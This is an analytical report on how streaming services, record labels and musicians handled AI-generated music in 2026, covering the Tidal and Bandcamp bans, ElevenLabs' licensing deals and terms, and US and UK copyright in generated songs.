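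Apple Music does less than any of these services. In 2026 it introduced tags for AI-generated music, lyrics and artwork, which rely on disclosure rather than detection. Media Drum World's *Tidal to delete 27m AI tracks* (2026) cited an industry guide's warning that listeners might not be able to see the labels yet.

### Bandcamp's ban

Bandcamp, which describes itself as an online record store and music community, announced on Reddit on January 13, 2026 that it prohibits music and audio "generated wholly or in substantial part by AI". Ars Technica's *Bandcamp bans purely AI-generated music from its platform* (2026) reported that Bandcamp also prohibits any use of AI tools to impersonate other artists or styles.

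Bandcamp's reason for its ban differs from those that streaming services usually give. Dan Melnick, its general manager, said that music was about the process and the musician's lived experience as well as the result. He compared someone who types a prompt and calls themselves a musician to someone who drives 26.2 miles and calls themselves a marathon runner, according to *AI-Generated Music* (2026), a commentary on the ban by the law firm CMS. This argument would apply even to an excellent, popular generated song, because it does not depend on fraud, volume or quality.

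The comparison is only partly convincing, because a car completing a marathon benefits nobody, while a listener can enjoy a song without knowing or caring who performed it. But Melnick's view fits Bandcamp better than it would fit Spotify. Many people go to a record store like Bandcamp to support particular musicians, and they would have good reason to feel cheated if there were no musician. A store can also choose what it stocks without claiming that everything else is worthless.

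### Tidal's change of policy

On June 29, 2026, Tidal published a policy under which it would accept AI-generated music but tag wholly AI-generated tracks and pay no royalties on them, according to Music Business Worldwide's *TIDAL to automatically tag AI-generated music… and block it from earning royalties*. The policy took effect on July 15. At the time, Tidal held that artists should be free to create with AI tools and that listeners should be able to choose what they hear, so it gave listeners a setting to filter out the tagged tracks. Tony Gervino, its editor-in-chief, said many subscribers did not want Tidal to prompt them to listen to such music, according to The Next Web (2026).

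On November 24, a little over four months after those rules took effect, Tidal announced that it would delete the tracks. Robert Andersen, who leads Tidal at its parent company, Block, said tagging and demonetizing had not been enough, since 43% of the tracks Tidal received over the previous 90 days were wholly AI-generated. In its statement, Tidal said musicians should be able to use the service without being "buried under tracks no one asked for" or copied by impersonators. It conceded that new artists also need time to find listeners, but argued that the music its subscribers are looking for gets lost among so many AI-generated tracks. MusicRadar's *Tidal is banning all 'entirely' AI-generated tracks* quotes that part of the statement at length.

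*TIDAL Bans 100% AI Music, Deleting 29 Million Tracks* (Houghton, 2026) gives the fullest account of Tidal's rules. From December 9, Tidal will delete tracks it judges fully AI-generated, bar distributors from delivering more, and reject submissions whose metadata identifies them as made entirely with AI tools. The rules also cover Tidal Upload, which lets artists submit music directly. Tidal will use an AI detector from the French company Ircam Amplify, which says the detector can recognize output from ElevenLabs, among others.

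Tidal had tagged about 27 million tracks, or 6.3% of its catalogue, by November 24, and Andersen expects to have deleted 29 million by early 2027. New tracks probably explain much of the difference. Tidal expects to reject 80,000 to 85,000 tracks a day once the ban begins, and at that rate about 1.2 million more would have arrived in the 15 days before the ban.

Tidal calls itself the first streaming service to take this step. Bandcamp acted ten months earlier, though it is primarily a store. The Fader reported in June that Qobuz, a smaller streaming service, already prohibited fully AI-generated content, but Giella says Qobuz labels such music and keeps it out of recommendations.

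Tidal's earlier refusal to pay for generated music did not stop the uploads, and it could hardly have done so. An uploader who already distributes a track to other services has little reason to leave Tidal out because it will not pay. YouTube's decision could affect uploaders more because more of their potential income is at stake. Tidal's ban will keep generated music off Tidal but, like its refusal to pay, will do little to reduce how much of it people make.

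### What the two bans cover

Tidal's announcements refer to music that is "wholly", "100%" or "solely" AI-generated. AI-assisted tracks may stay as long as they are "not the sole outputs" of generators such as Suno and Google's Lyria, according to What Hi-Fi?'s *Tidal bans 100% AI-generated music in a first for major streaming services*. Bandcamp also prohibits music generated "in substantial part" by AI, which rules out many tracks that Tidal will accept.

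If a singer generates a complete backing track and records her own voice over it, Tidal should accept the song because a person performs the lead vocal. Bandcamp could well reject it because a model made everything except the voice. The band in the earlier example, which replaced one bridge with generated strings, can publish its song on Tidal and probably on Bandcamp, but Bandcamp has not said how large a generated part must be to count as substantial.

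The bans also differ on songwriting. Tidal's covers only recordings for now, so it still allows a human band's recording of a song that a model wrote. Bandcamp's rule applies to "music and audio", which could be read to include compositions. Bandcamp also goes further on imitation, since its ban on using AI to impersonate "styles" might cover a prompt that asks for the sound of a particular soul label, even if the song copies no one's voice.

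Tidal's narrower wording is easier to apply and less likely to catch working musicians by mistake, but it is also easier to evade. Someone could add a few seconds of real tambourine to a generated song and argue that it is no longer solely the output of a model. That argument would fail under Bandcamp's wording, but honest producers would have to guess where the limit is.

### One song on six services

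Suppose someone uses ElevenMusic to make the slow soul ballad about a missed train, then downloads it and releases it under their own name. They wrote the lyrics, the model produced everything else, and they disclose this wherever a service asks. The table applies if a distributor accepts the song and its plays are genuine.

| Service and date | Upload? | Recommend? | Label? | Pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
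| Spotify (badge since September 2026; update of October 20, 2026) | Yes | Yes, unless Spotify considers it slop or spam | In the song credits, if disclosed; no AI Persona badge for a real person | Yes, after 1,000 streams |
| Deezer (tags since June 2025; filter due by the end of 2026) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, except for fraudulent streams |
| YouTube (labels since October 2026; pay rule announced December 4, 2026) | Yes | Less, if YouTube considers it low quality | Yes | No subscription money; advertising money possible |
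| Apple Music (tags introduced in 2026) | Yes | No AI restriction reported | If disclosed | No AI restriction reported |
| Bandcamp (since January 13, 2026) | No | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| Tidal (July 15 to December 8, 2026) | Yes | Listeners can filter it out | Yes | No |
| Tidal (from December 9, 2026) | No | n/a | n/a | n/a |

The user could also publish the ballad directly to SoundCloud, where it would carry a tool tag and, under SoundCloud's stated policy, earn nothing. The song could therefore earn more on Spotify and Apple Music. If the user credited it to an invented singer, however, Spotify would badge the profile and keep the song out of recommendations.

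### Honest users under a ban

A ban applies equally to a nurse who writes lyrics after work and to someone who uploads 10,000 songs and plays them with bots. Tidal's rule covers any recording produced entirely by a model, regardless of how many tracks the person has released or why.

Tidal's best answer is that almost nobody will miss these songs. It says 96% of the tagged tracks had no plays in the previous three months. But the other 4%, about 1.1 million tracks, were played. Some of those plays will have come from bots or the uploaders, and others from people who liked a song. It is also hard to know how unusual 96% is without the same figure for human recordings, many of which go unheard too.

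The statistic also weakens part of Tidal's case. A track that nobody plays takes no listening time from other music, and Tidal had already stopped paying for the tracks it tagged. The remaining problems are clutter in search results and new releases, impersonation, and the cost of storing and processing files, which Houghton emphasizes. Tidal could reduce the clutter by keeping tagged tracks out of recommendations, as Deezer does, and it already removes suspected impersonations automatically. A ban handles all of this more simply and lets Tidal make a promise that subscribers can understand. But for listeners, its advantage over Deezer's approach looks fairly small.

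Bans also discourage disclosure. Tidal will reject a track labeled as fully AI-generated in its metadata, but an unlabeled track will get through unless the detector catches it. Honest users are therefore the easiest to exclude. Rules on pay give uploaders a weaker reason to hide AI use. Spotify's promise not to penalize disclosure avoids this problem, which is an advantage for any service that wants to know what it is hosting.

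### Mistakes in detection

Human musicians may also lose tracks by mistake. IBTimes UK's *Tidal's AI Purge Could Mistakenly Delete 290,000 Real Songs* multiplied the 29 million tracks due for deletion by Ircam Amplify's advertised 1% false-positive rate. This calculation is wrong because a false-positive rate is the share of human recordings that a detector wrongly flags, so it has to be multiplied by the number of human recordings the detector checks.

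Tidal's figures imply a catalogue of about 430 million tracks, about 400 million of them untagged. If the detector checked all the untagged tracks and wrongly flagged 1%, it would mislabel about 4 million human recordings as AI-generated. At the much lower rate Houghton gives, under 0.02%, it would mislabel fewer than about 80,000. The estimate depends far more on which of these two published rates is used than on anything else.

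Tidal's experience so far points toward the lower number. A spokesperson told Rolling Stone that closer review had confirmed the vast majority of appeals decisions, but conceded that a small number of false positives was inevitable. If 4 million of the 27 million tagged tracks were human recordings, roughly one tag in seven would be wrong, and many more musicians would probably win their appeals. This is only indirect evidence, since some musicians may never notice a tag on an old song, and a reviewer who relies on the same software could repeat its mistake.

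Even 80,000 errors would matter to the people affected. An error also does more harm when the penalty is greater. A musician whose track Deezer wrongly tags loses recommendations but can still send fans a link, while a track that Tidal wrongly bans stays off the service until an appeal succeeds. A careful service would accept weaker evidence for leaving a song out of a playlist than for deleting it. Tidal's decision to act only on wholly generated recordings partly reflects this.

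Bandcamp appears to rely on user reports and manual review to enforce its ban, but CMS noted a study in which 97% of participants could not tell whether tracks were wholly AI-generated. Moderators can look at other evidence, such as an account that releases an album every day, but they will probably miss a person who uploads one generated song and doesn't disclose it. The ban may still work reasonably well as a statement of what Bandcamp's community expects, since most people follow a clear rule when they have little to gain from breaking it.

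### Licensed and unlicensed models

All of these policies depend on how much of a track AI made, or who appears to have made it. Ed Newton-Rex proposed a different test in *It's time for streaming services to act on AI music* (August 2024), arguing that services should ban music from AI products that do not license their training data, or give that music less weight in royalties and recommendations. He reasoned that such products use musicians' work without permission and then dilute those musicians' royalties.

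Under that test, a service would look first at the model that generated the missed-train ballad. ElevenLabs has agreements with Merlin, Kobalt and Universal, so it could at least argue for better treatment than a company that trained without permission. Tidal's ban, as reported, makes no exception for companies with such agreements. According to Tidal, 94% of the tracks it tagged came from Suno, which leaves about 1.6 million from all other generators, including ElevenLabs.

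There is a sound argument for restricting AI-generated songs whether or not the model's training data was licensed, since they take up the same space in a catalogue either way. But licensing matters a great deal to the people whose recordings were used to train the model. In October 2026 Universal's chief executive, Lucian Grainge, said that unethically made AI tracks should never earn money on the same basis as music with real and lasting demand, and asked why a music service would want to host them at all, according to ETV Bharat's *YouTube ਨੇ AI Music Monetisation ਦੇ ਨਿਯਮਾਂ ਵਿੱਚ ਕੀਤਾ ਬਦਲਾਅ* (2026).

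## What record companies, publishers and musicians want

The large record companies and publishers mostly accept AI-generated music if they have licensed the songs and recordings used for training, can limit how people use the results, and receive part of the income. Musicians are more divided. Some hope for new income, some object that a record company can agree to such a deal without asking them, and some do not want generated songs, licensed or not.

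A recorded song normally has two copyrights: one in the composition, usually held by the songwriters and their publishers, and one in the recording, usually owned by a record company. A developer may therefore need two training licences for a single song, each giving a rights holder's permission to use the music to train a model. Suno argued that it needed neither. It says that learning from copyrighted recordings is fair use, a doctrine in US law that permits some unlicensed copying. The courts had not settled the question by October 2026, according to Mint's *Record labels are in a spin over AI music*.

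Warner Music Group licensed its music to Suno instead of waiting for a court ruling. Its chief executive, Robert Kyncl, said it did so because a ruling might take years, while a partner that drops the fair-use argument starts paying now.

### ElevenLabs' agreements with Merlin and Kobalt

ElevenLabs sought licences before any record company sued it over music. On August 5, 2025, it announced agreements with the publisher Kobalt and Merlin, which acts for 30,000 independent labels and distributors. Billboard reported that both agreements are opt-in, so music is used for training only if its rights holders choose to include it.

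At first, few songs could qualify. Music Business Worldwide's *Kobalt's AI deal with Suno rival ElevenLabs guarantees publishing 'parity'* reports that Kobalt had to control all of the mechanical rights in a composition (the rights to reproduce it), and Merlin had to clear the matching recording. If two people wrote a song and only one of them was with Kobalt, the song was ineligible even if both wanted to take part. Songs by Kobalt writers that came out on a major label were also ineligible.

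Kobalt told its writers that the model's output would contain no lyrics, song titles or artist names, presumably meaning existing ones, since ElevenMusic does write lyrics. It also promised that the output would contain no identifiable soundalikes, and that watermarks and audio fingerprints would track how people use it. An outside company would detect and block copyrighted material in generated tracks. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Eleven Music, new AI rival to Suno, launches with Kobalt, Merlin deals*, ElevenLabs' terms barred prompts containing the name of an artist, songwriter, song, album, publisher or label, or a distinctive part of a song's lyrics. Users also could not imitate a recording artist's voice in a misleading way.

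These safeguards protect particular songs and singers from copying, but they don't stop a user from asking for a slow soul ballad, which may worry a soul singer more than copying does.

### How the royalty pool works

Kobalt's writers receive a portion of a royalty pool based on their share of the works ElevenLabs used for training. These portions are then weighted by "digital proxies", which measure how popular the songs are on other platforms. Billboard's source would not say which measures Kobalt uses. Merlin's agreement reportedly has a similar payment structure.

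The publishing and recording sides each get roughly half of the royalties. That is unusually good for songwriters, since publishing typically gets about 25% of streaming royalties. Kobalt also obtained a most-favoured-nation clause, which automatically improves its terms if a record company negotiates better ones.

Suppose $8,000 of a $16,000 pool goes to the publishing side, and only three writers have opted in. Ana has 50 songs in the training set, Ben has 30 and Cara has 20. Cara's songs are much more popular, so each counts four times. Kobalt has not published the exact weighting, so this invented example multiplies the number of songs by the weight. It also ignores the publisher's cut.

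| Writer | Songs | Payment by number of songs alone | Popularity weight | Weighted songs | Weighted payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50 | $4,000 | 1 | 50 | $2,500 |
| Ben | 30 | $2,400 | 1 | 30 | $1,500 |
| Cara | 20 | $1,600 | 4 | 80 | $4,000 |
| Total | 100 | $8,000 | | 160 | $8,000 |

Each weighted song earns $50, which is $8,000 divided by 160. Cara supplied a fifth of the songs and receives half of the money.

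What users generate does not affect this payment. If a thousand people published songs that sounded rather like Ben's, Ben would still receive $1,500. ElevenLabs therefore does not have to trace each generated song back to the recordings that influenced it, which would be very difficult. But a writer whose style is especially useful to the model earns nothing extra.

Payments also shrink as more people join, unless the pool grows. If a fourth writer joined with 160 weighted songs and the pool stayed at $8,000, Ana, Ben and Cara would each receive half as much. The real pool's size is not public, so writers deciding whether to opt in cannot easily estimate what they would earn.

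### From background music to songs for listeners

In its August 2025 email, Kobalt described the model as the basis for a production music library that would make custom audio "for studios, brands and creators". Production music is the background music that companies license for advertisements, videos and television. Kobalt gave background music for brands, novelty songs and material for social media as examples, and told writers that the model was not meant to replace traditional uses of their work.

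ElevenLabs relaunched ElevenMusic for ordinary music fans in April 2026. Billboard said this appeared to be a significant change in the company's business plan, and could not determine whether the original payment formula still applied. When PYMNTS's *ElevenLabs Opened a Music Store While Taylor Swift Lawyered Up* covered the consumer service, ElevenLabs had still not disclosed how it divides the money. Six months later, users could publish ElevenMusic songs on SoundCloud.

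Generated background music competes mainly with music written for production libraries, so a pop songwriter might license a song for that purpose without much worry. But a generated ballad on SoundCloud competes for the same listeners as the songwriter's own ballads.

But the writers had some warning. ElevenLabs said at the 2025 launch that everyday users could make music with the model, and some of its paid plans already allowed customers to send certain songs to streaming services. Kobalt called its description "the basic concept", so the contract may well permit consumer songs. A writer who opted in could have no legal complaint but still feel that they had agreed to something else.

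The writers could also benefit from the change. If the pool is a share of ElevenLabs' music revenue, a popular app would increase the pool. Kobalt's two-year agreement would end around August 2027 if it began when the companies announced it. Kobalt can then negotiate over a product that its writers can see and use.

It is also unclear how much of Kobalt's and Merlin's music was used to train the app's current model. ElevenLabs reportedly trained its basic 2025 model on production music and reserved the two catalogues for a later version, Eleven Music Pro. It had also signed a training deal with SourceAudio, which licenses millions of songs for film, television and advertising. In April 2026, ElevenLabs described ElevenMusic as "fully licensed", which would be true whether the model was trained on all these catalogues or only on SourceAudio's.

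### What the Universal agreement covers

On September 10, 2026, ElevenLabs announced a multi-year licensing agreement with Universal, its first with a major label. Under the agreement, ElevenLabs will launch a platform where fans can make remixes, mashups and new versions of songs by participating artists. The platform was still in development when the agreement was announced.

The agreement does not appear to cover the songs that users now send to SoundCloud. In the announcement, ElevenLabs (2026) said that the new platform would be "distinct and offered separately from our existing music products", and listed ElevenMusic among those products. *Universal e ElevenLabs* (Bai, 2026) noted that ElevenLabs had built ElevenMusic without a licence from any major label. The companies had not announced any participating artists, launch date or financial terms.

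ElevenLabs announced the SoundCloud deal only eight weeks after the Universal agreement, so readers of both announcements might wrongly assume that Universal had approved the publication of ElevenMusic songs on SoundCloud. ElevenLabs and Universal plan further products together, so Universal's music could reach ElevenMusic later, but they have not announced that.

### Should a generated song leave the service?

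Universal prefers a "walled garden", a service whose users can make and play AI music but cannot download it or publish it elsewhere. Michael Nash, its chief digital officer, explained in Billboard's *UMG's Chief Digital Officer Talks Udio Deal, Suno Lawsuit* (2026) that if fans make new versions of an artist's songs and post them on Spotify or TikTok, those versions compete with the artist. He also doubted that Universal could persuade artists to opt in to a service that allowed this.

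When Universal and the song generator Udio settled a lawsuit in October 2025, Udio turned off downloads and gave users 48 hours to retrieve songs they had already made, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Universal and Suno are in a PR battle over 'walled gardens'*. Udio's chief executive, Andrew Sanchez, defended the restriction in Music Business Worldwide's *Udio CEO Andrew Sanchez on 'walled gardens' in AI music*, saying that most rights holders and artists need tight control before they are comfortable with the technology. He left open the possibility of letting songs leave Udio in a few years if everyone involved agreed.

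Universal also objects to generated songs that do not borrow from a particular artist, if they take a share of artists' royalties. Nash said this was one reason Universal withdrew its music from TikTok for about three months in 2024. TikTok had proposed to pay for AI-generated music on the same basis as music by artists. In September 2026, days after announcing its agreement with ElevenLabs, Universal sued DistroKid, which distributes independent musicians' recordings to streaming services. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Universal Music Group accuses music distributor of spreading 'AI slop' in lawsuit* (2026), Universal accused DistroKid of spreading AI-generated slop that diverts listeners and revenue from artists, and pointed to an account called "Lofi Chill" that had released 4,562 tracks in a year.

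Suno takes the opposite view. Its chief music officer, Paul Sinclair, argued for "open studios", where people can take their songs with them. He wrote that if the industry had locked music into closed systems over the past 25 years, streaming would not exist in its current form and bedroom producers would not have had hits. Warner accepted a version of this in November 2025, when it licensed its music to Suno on terms that let users download songs within limits. Its agreement with Udio, however, requires a closed service.

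Kyncl gave his reasons in Music Business Worldwide's *Robert Kyncl justifies Suno deal, as UMG and Sony press on*. He said Suno already had a large audience, and if record companies shut it down, its users would move to unlicensed models in places the companies cannot reach. He compared the dispute to YouTube's early years, when he worked there and helped replace copyright lawsuits with licensing deals. But he shares part of Universal's concern. He thinks the riskier possibility is a mass of average AI music that people play in the background and that takes money from artists and songwriters.

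The major labels' positions in the autumn of 2026 were as follows.

| Company | Suno | Udio | May generated songs leave the service? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | Suing | Licensed | No |
| Warner | Licensed | Licensed | Yes on Suno, with download limits; no on Udio |
| Sony | Suing | Suing | Reportedly opposed to unrestricted sharing |

The description of Sony's view comes from Bandwagon, which reported that Sony's and Universal's talks with Suno had stalled over this question. Among smaller companies, BMG licensed its music to Suno in August 2026 and Believe followed in September. Merlin and Kobalt have agreements with both Udio, which is closed, and ElevenLabs, which is not.

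By Universal's standard, ElevenMusic is an open service, and direct publishing to SoundCloud makes it more open. Nash's argument about derivatives applies only partly, because a song generated from a short description is not a new version of any one artist's recording. His argument about royalties applies more directly, though SoundCloud's refusal to monetize fully AI-generated songs would address much of it. Fans would use the planned Universal platform, however, to rework the music of named artists. Nash would presumably want that platform closed, but ElevenLabs did not say in its announcement whether fans could take their remixes elsewhere.

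### When a label agrees for its musicians

Companies often describe their agreements as opt-in, but the label rather than the artist may be the one opting in, because a typical major-label contract gives the label considerable control over the artist's recordings. In the Los Angeles Times article *Why some musicians aren't happy about labels signing AI deals with platforms* (2026), entertainment lawyer Jane Davidson said she expected some artists to say they had never authorized this use of their music.

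Under Warner's agreement with Suno, artists can decide whether Suno's users may work with their names, voices, likenesses and compositions. It is much less clear whether they can also keep their recordings out of training. Neither company disclosed how many songs Warner had supplied or whether artists could opt out, according to Vice's *Suno Is Now (Legally) Training AI on Licensed Music* (2026).

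Session musicians usually have even less control, because they play on recordings that belong to others. On June 5, 2026, their union, the American Federation of Musicians (AFM), sued Universal and Warner over recordings the labels had licensed to Suno and Udio. According to mxdwn's *Musicians Union Sues Universal and Warner Over AI Use* (2026), the union said the labels had paid its members nothing and had refused to say whose recordings were involved.

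The case is mainly about how to interpret Article 21 of the union's contract with the labels. According to the union, the article requires a label to notify it and pay the musicians when someone uses a recording for a purpose the contract does not cover. The union argues that training a generative model is such a "new use". Universal replied that the article applies only if another AFM agreement already sets a rate for that use, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians' union files amended lawsuit against Universal and Warner*. Warner accused the union of using the court to gain an advantage in contract negotiations, in which AI is a central issue.

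At a hearing on July 21, Judge Edgardo Ramos asked whether an underlying agreement for AI existed, and the union's lawyer conceded that it did not. Universal's lawyers then argued that a payment measured by a nonexistent agreement amounts to nothing, according to Crazyminds' *Los sellos usan las palabras de la AFM contra la AFM*. This is a serious problem for the union, but a clause about new uses would be of limited value if it excluded any use too new to have an agreed price.

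The union also accuses the labels of inconsistency. When the labels sued Suno and Udio in 2024, they said AI-generated music was replacing human artists' work and diluting their royalties. They have since licensed their recordings to the same companies, and now say the contract entitles the musicians on those recordings to nothing. *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts* (Houghton, 2026) reports that the judge was considering the labels' motions to dismiss the case in mid-September. If he lets the case proceed, the labels may have to disclose their confidential AI agreements and which recordings they licensed.

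Even if the musicians won completely, they would get notice and payment but not the right to refuse. The lawsuit therefore supports the claim that labels should share the money more strongly than the claim that each musician should decide.

In a separate case, the singer-songwriter Jason Isbell and other musicians filed a proposed class action against Suno in August 2026, alleging that it lets users generate songs that evoke particular artists without those artists' permission. They rely on the right of publicity, which protects a person's identity. They say this right belongs to performers no matter who owns their recordings. If they are right, a licence from a label could not resolve their claims. Suno disputes the claims.

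None of these musicians is suing ElevenLabs, and its agreements look better on this point. Kobalt wrote to its songwriters individually and let them choose. But Merlin's members are labels and distributors, so whether a band has any say may depend on its contract with its label. The reported terms of both agreements do not mention session musicians.

### Competition from licensed music

For some musicians, the main problem is the volume of AI-generated music, which consent to training does not solve. A model trained on licensed data can still produce a practically unlimited number of songs. Kerr, in *ElevenLabs and the new logic of licensed AI music*, argued that this makes ElevenLabs' launch more revealing than the familiar fights over unlicensed training.

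An opt-in system also leaves out many of the people it affects. Songwriters who decline ElevenLabs' offer, or never receive one, get nothing from the pool but still compete with the model's songs. SoundCloud's promise about training on uploads does not help them, because ElevenLabs trained the model elsewhere. If enough other writers take part, a songwriter who refuses loses the royalties without preventing the competition, so even reluctant writers have a reason to join.

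Michelle Lewis, who leads Songwriters of North America, objected more fundamentally. "Nobody asked for this. We like our job," she told the Los Angeles Times, adding that the process is what makes the job interesting. Better royalties would not resolve her objection, because she wants to keep doing the work itself. Damon Krukowski, of the union United Musicians & Allied Workers, was more worried about bargaining power. He said the major labels were imagining an industry without artists who could push back.

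Other critics accept some uses of AI. In The Trichordist's *Say No to Suno*, representatives of artists welcomed AI as a creative tool and as a way for fans to interact with music. They objected to the mass distribution of AI-generated works that draw on musicians' recordings and dilute their royalties. ElevenLabs licensed music for training, which addresses part of their objection, but ElevenMusic now helps users distribute the results.

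Universal has argued in court that AI output competes with human writers. It and two other publishers are suing Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, for training on song lyrics without permission. At a hearing on October 21, 2026, the publishers' lawyer said users had asked Claude for lyrics nearly 120,000 times in six months and that such models could easily overwhelm the market. Anthropic's lawyer replied that the publishers could not identify any specific harm, and that Universal had called AI "overwhelmingly a net positive" for the music industry, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic, music publishers square off on 'fair use' defence*. The judge also questioned whether Claude's lyrics threatened the publishers' market.

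Universal's two views are consistent if it earns more from licences than it loses to competition. But a licence pays only for the use of music in training, and a particular musician may lose more or less than that payment.

### How the companies reply

In the Los Angeles Times' *Musicians shortchanged by AI deals with labels, lawsuit alleges* (2026), Universal said its agreements ensure payment for artists and songwriters, and that it also campaigns for protective laws and sues companies that misuse music. Warner said it was setting up safeguards on behalf of artists everywhere. Both said they were negotiating with the AFM.

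Their best argument is that the technology would not disappear if they refused to license. Nash said that opposing new technology was futile and even counterproductive, and that every technological disruption of the past century had eventually been good for the industry. That may be true of the industry's revenue, but it is less reassuring for session players, because the dispute is over their share of it.

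The labels can also point to new income. In a note to staff obtained by Axios, Kyncl said Warner's artists and songwriters will share in Suno's revenue (*Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters set to*, 2026). Universal estimates that 20–30% of streaming customers would pay up to twice their current subscription for AI features aimed at devoted fans. Such features would depend on well-known artists, giving them some bargaining power, but an obscure songwriter whose work is one of millions in a training set would have very little.

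How much of the money reaches musicians will depend on their contracts. *What UMG's AI Partnerships with Udio and Stability AI Mean for Artists*, from the law firm Manatt, lists several questions for artists to ask, including whether they can audit the payments and whether AI income counts towards recoupment. Recoupment means that a label keeps an artist's royalties until they cover the money it advanced. If AI income counts, an artist who still owed $50,000 could earn $2,000 from AI licensing and receive no cash, because the label would put the money towards the debt.

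ElevenLabs replies that it works with musicians, not around them. Derek Cournoyer, its music strategy lead, said at the April relaunch that this principle guided both the licensed model and the company's commercial approach. ElevenLabs has a better case than developers who trained first and negotiated after being sued. Its case would be stronger if it published what it pays and told Kobalt's writers whether the 2025 formula still applies to songs that users now publish on SoundCloud.

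Well-known artists' responses give some evidence of how convincing musicians find these arguments. Nash hopes that 1,000 Universal artists will opt in to AI products, but by early October 2026, Universal, Warner, Spotify and Suno had not named any big star who had done so. Some stars may have been waiting to see the products or negotiating over money, and others may not want strangers to remix their songs.

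## Who owns a published track and what it can earn

Whether someone can earn money from an ElevenMusic song on SoundCloud depends on ElevenLabs' terms, copyright law and SoundCloud's payment rules. Permission from ElevenLabs doesn't settle the other two, so a user can be free to publish a song but own the copyright in only a small part of it and earn nothing when people play it.

### What ElevenLabs lets users do

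Under ElevenLabs' *Music Terms* (2026), which took their current form on October 9, users keep all rights in the music they generate "as between you and ElevenLabs". This means only that ElevenLabs will not claim the song. The company cannot give a user a copyright that the law does not recognize. The terms also require users to check a song before publishing it and to guarantee that their use of it violates nobody's rights. If a generated chorus closely matches an existing one, the user could break that guarantee without having heard the original.

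A user's plan determines what else they may do. ElevenLabs (2025) set stricter limits when it released its first music model, then changed them in its *Eleven Music v1 Terms* (2025) and again this October.

| Date of terms | Commercial use on the free plan | Plans that allow release on streaming services | Plans that require a credit to ElevenLabs |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 14, 2025 | No | Starter to Business, but not Free or Enterprise | Not specified |
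| November 25, 2025 | No | Creator to Business; Enterprise by agreement | Free to Business |
| October 9, 2026 | Yes, except film, TV, radio and larger commercial games | Creator and above | Free only |

Most users have gained rights since 2025. Creator subscribers, for example, can now use songs in podcasts and paid advertisements, which they could not do in November 2025. Starter subscribers, however, have lost the right to release songs on streaming services.

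The free plan's new commercial rights are of limited use because its users cannot download their music. An older ElevenLabs help page, *Can I publish the content I generate on the platform?*, still prohibits free users from any commercial use of their output. The October terms are newer and more specific, so they are probably the better guide.

### Do these terms cover ElevenMusic?

The table lists ElevenLabs' general plans, not ElevenMusic's. The October terms do not name ElevenMusic, but they apply to ElevenLabs' music generation through any interface the company provides, so the ownership clause very likely covers the app too.

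It is much less clear which streaming rules apply. ElevenLabs' general Pro plan allows 304 minutes of generated music a month, whereas ElevenMusic Pro allows 1,000 songs, or about 3,000 minutes if each lasts three minutes. Free ElevenMusic users can make five songs a day, which at that length would exceed the general free plan's 11-minute monthly limit on the first day. ElevenLabs evidently did not write the general plans' limits for ElevenMusic, and it may not have written the streaming rules for the app either.

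If the general free plan's rules applied to free ElevenMusic users, they could not release a song on any streaming service, and ElevenLabs' *Music Marketplace* page counts SoundCloud as one. A free user who chose Save to SoundCloud would then break ElevenLabs' terms by using ElevenLabs' own feature. The company would find it hard to enforce the rule against that person, but someone who downloaded the same song and released it on Spotify would have a weaker defence.

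ElevenMusic Pro subscribers are probably in a better position, since they can use their downloads elsewhere, but White mentions a commercial licence only for ElevenCreative. Anyone planning a paid release should ask ElevenLabs whether their ElevenMusic plan allows it.

### After the three free months

Under the October terms, a song stays subject to the plan the user had when they created it, even if they later cancel or move to a cheaper plan. The November 2025 terms had the same rule. If ElevenMusic follows this rule, an Artist Pro subscriber who generates a song during the three free months keeps the Pro rights to it when the offer ends. Songs made afterwards on the free plan would have only free-plan rights.

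The rights to songs the subscriber made before accepting the offer are less clear. An upgrade extends the new plan's rights to everything already in the account, but after a downgrade, each song is subject to the plan under which it was created, which for these songs was the free plan. Read literally, the terms would give an old song Pro rights for three months and then remove them. ElevenLabs may not have intended this, but a cautious subscriber would regenerate an important song during the free months instead of relying on the upgrade.

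### What US copyright protects

US copyright law protects only works with a human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (March 2025), a federal appeals court upheld the US Copyright Office's refusal to register an image because the applicant, Stephen Thaler, had listed a machine as its sole author. In March 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal. Thaler had also argued that he was the author because he built and used the machine, but the appeals court did not consider this argument because he raised it too late. The ruling therefore does not establish how much a person must contribute to count as the author.

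In the second part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, published in January 2025, the Copyright Office concluded that with current technology, prompts alone do not give users enough control over a model's output to make them its authors. The Office said that rewriting a prompt many times does not change this, and compared it to rolling dice again.

However, people keep the copyright in material they wrote themselves if it is still perceptible in the output. They can also own their creative changes to generated material, or a creative arrangement of it. Courts do not have to follow the Copyright Office's view, but the Office applies it when deciding what to register.

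The table applies this approach to three songs. It treats lyrics, music and recording separately because each can have a different author.

| Song | Lyrics | Music | Recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| A song generated from one short prompt | No protection | No protection | No protection |
| The missed-train ballad, with the user's own lyrics | Protected | No protection | No protection |
| A generated backing under a human vocal | Protected if a person wrote them | Vocal melody protected if a person wrote it; backing not protected | Vocal protected; backing not protected |

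AI Musicpreneur (2026) wrote that AI-generated music has no copyright protection under US law, which is fair for the first song but too broad for the other two. The user could object if a stranger uploaded a copy of the whole ballad, because it contains their lyrics, but would probably have no claim if the stranger separated the stems and used only the instrumental. A singer could stop someone from copying her vocal, but not from releasing the same generated backing with a different voice.

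Editing may add some copyright protection. Someone who builds a song from many chosen sections in ElevenMusic's Composer could claim copyright in the arrangement, but not in the individual sections. In January 2025, the Copyright Office accepted a comparable claim for *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, an image whose maker had selected and combined many generated parts. Picking the best of four finished versions of a song would almost certainly not be enough.

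To register a song, a user must tell the Office about any AI-generated material that is more than trivial and exclude it from the claim. For the ballad, that would leave only the lyrics. Americans normally have to register a work before suing someone for copying it, so the limits of the claim matter in a dispute.

### A different rule in the United Kingdom

When a computer generates a musical work with no human author, British law treats the person who made "the arrangements necessary" for its creation as the author (Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, section 9(3)). Copyright in such a work lasts 50 years from the end of the year in which it was made.

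The ballad's music, which has no protection in the United States, could therefore have an owner in Britain. Either the user, who wrote the prompt, or ElevenLabs, which built and runs the model, could claim to have made the necessary arrangements. ElevenLabs' promise to leave all rights with the user should settle which of them owns the music, so it is more useful in Britain than in the United States.

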